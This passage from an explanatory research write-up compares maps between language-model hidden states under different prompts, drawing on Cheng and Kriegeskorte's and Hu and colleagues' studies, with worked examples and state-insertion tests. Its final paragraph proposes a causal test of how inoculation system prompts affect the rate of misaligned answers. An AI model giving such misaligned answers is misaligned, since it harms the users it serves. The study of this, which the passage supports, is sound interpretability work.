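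| Item-specific | (5, 0, 5) | (0, 5, −5) | (−5, 0, 5) | (0, −5, −5) |

In all twelve cases the angle is 45°, the norm ratio is 1.41 and the displacement has length 5. A researcher who reported these numbers for every item could not tell the three changes apart, but the fitted maps can:

| Change | R², translation | R², rotation with uniform scaling | R², affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
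| Common rotation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-specific | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The item-specific change adds +5 or −5 in the third coordinate. A neural network could memorise four such signs, so the test needs held-out items. If the signs are random, no map can predict them for new items.

Comparing displacements with one another, as Hu and colleagues did for words, separates the common shift from the other two changes. It doesn't separate the rotation from the remaining change, even though the rotation follows one exact rule, because the displacements cancel on average in both.

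### How much each class explained

Translation accounted for the largest share of the change in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's models. It dominated the early layers and remained substantial at every depth. The affine class added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while scaling per axis and nonlinear maps added the least. These additions came mainly from the middle and deep layers and tended to peak in the final ones. The order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair, including specific yes-or-no questions and pairs that began with an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?"

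A rotation about the origin looks like a translation when the states share a large mean, so attributing most of the variance to translation doesn't show that the prompt works by adding a vector. Suppose two items have the states (10, 1) and (10, −1), and prompt B rotates the whole space by 90°, giving (−1, 10) and (1, 10). Each squared displacement is 202, of which the movement of the mean from (10, 0) to (0, 10) accounts for 200. The analysis therefore attributes 99 per cent of the variance to translation and 1 per cent to rotation, although the prompt only rotated the space.

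This bias can't explain every difference between the models. The baseline cosine was much higher in OPT-6.7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, yet the smaller OPT model in this study relied less on translation in its early layers than Llama did. Dividing each later share by the part that translation leaves unexplained would make the models easier to compare. Rotation would then get 100 per cent in the example of the two rotated items.

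The shares for rotation are probably too low for another reason. The 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096 dimensions, but no fit used more than 1,536 texts, so the training items don't determine how to rotate most directions. The Procrustes solution rotates these directions arbitrarily, so it maps any part of a new item's state that lies in them to an unrelated direction. The regularised regression behind the affine map sets such parts to zero, which causes less error. This difference in estimation may explain some of the affine map's lead over rotation, though the effect is small if the activations vary mainly along a few directions.

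Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested other wordings, which isn't possible with one template per condition. They fitted the maps to three paraphrases of prompt B and predicted the states under the original wording. In Llama, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, they did nearly as well mainly in deeper layers. Changing the texts had a larger effect than changing the wording. When Llama's maps were fitted to the stories and tested on the short passages, translation explained much less in the deeper layers.

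Hu and colleagues had earlier fitted maps between prompts for the numbers 1 to 9. They put each number into sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other tasks, and read the hidden state at the number. After the best rotation and uniform scaling, the arrangements of the nine numbers under different tasks differed by an average disparity of about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, however, the main directions of variation under one task usually explained less than a fifth of the variance under another. The arrangement of the numbers therefore stayed similar across tasks while its directions changed, much as in the common rotation above.

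They also report canonical correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between most tasks. These are weaker evidence because the method looks for the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate best, and they did not test those combinations on held-out items. With 45 sentences per task and 25 components from each task, for example, at least six of the correlations would be exactly 1 for any data.

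### Inserting the mapped states

A map can predict most of the displacement and still miss the feature that the new prompt is about. Suppose the first coordinate represents a story's topic and the second its emotion. Under a prompt about topics, four stories have the states (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so stories on the same topic are closest together. Under a prompt about emotions, their states are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), so stories with the same emotion are closest. No translation or rotation can move every story to its new state, because both preserve all distances, and uniform scaling preserves the order of those distances. The map has to shrink the first coordinate and stretch the second. If topic and emotion lie diagonally to the coordinates, scaling each coordinate separately also fails, and the map has to mix them.

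Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the affine map was the simplest that came close to the task structure under prompt B. They measured this by comparing the distances between items with the distances expected from the attribute that prompt B asks about. Per-axis scaling helped somewhat, the affine map helped much more, and the nonlinear map added a smaller gain. The first two classes of map can't change the order of the distances, so per-axis scaling was the only serious alternative to the affine map among the simpler classes.

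To test the effect on answers, they ran the model under prompt A on held-out items only, replaced the state at the last prompt token in one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. Translation alone moved the answers considerably towards those for prompt B, and each later class of map brought them closer.

Their examples suggest that a common shift can change which question the model answers without supplying the correct answer for each image. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, prompt A was "What is the capital of France?" and prompt B asked how many people were in the image. The unmodified model answered "Paris" for all seven images. After translation by the common shift, it answered "two" whatever the image showed. After rotation with uniform scaling, five of the seven answers matched those the model gave when it received the actual state from prompt B. The affine map also matched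 five, and the nonlinear map matched six.

When prompt A instead asked whether there were any people in the image, translation alone produced several different counts, including "five" and "four". The state under that prompt may already have contained the number of people in a form that later layers could use. These are a few selected examples. In the France example, the affine map did no better than the rotation, although it recovers the distances between items far better, so a map can recover the task structure better without recovering the answers better.

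The inserted state also replaces only one token's vector in one layer, whereas changing the prompt alters the states at many positions. Later layers can still attend to the words of prompt A. *Steer Like the LLM* imitates a prompt by estimating a separate steering strength for each token position, which a single map at the last token can't do.

The same procedure could provide the causal test missing from Kwon and colleagues' study. A researcher could fit a map from the states under an ordinary system prompt to those under the inoculation prompt, then insert the mapped states while the model runs under the ordinary prompt. If a map that only translates the states raised the rate of misaligned answers, a shift common to all questions would be enough to bring the behavior back. The projection of each system prompt's displacement onto that shift would then be a more direct predictor than the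 raw cosine, because the shared mean cancels out of the displacement.
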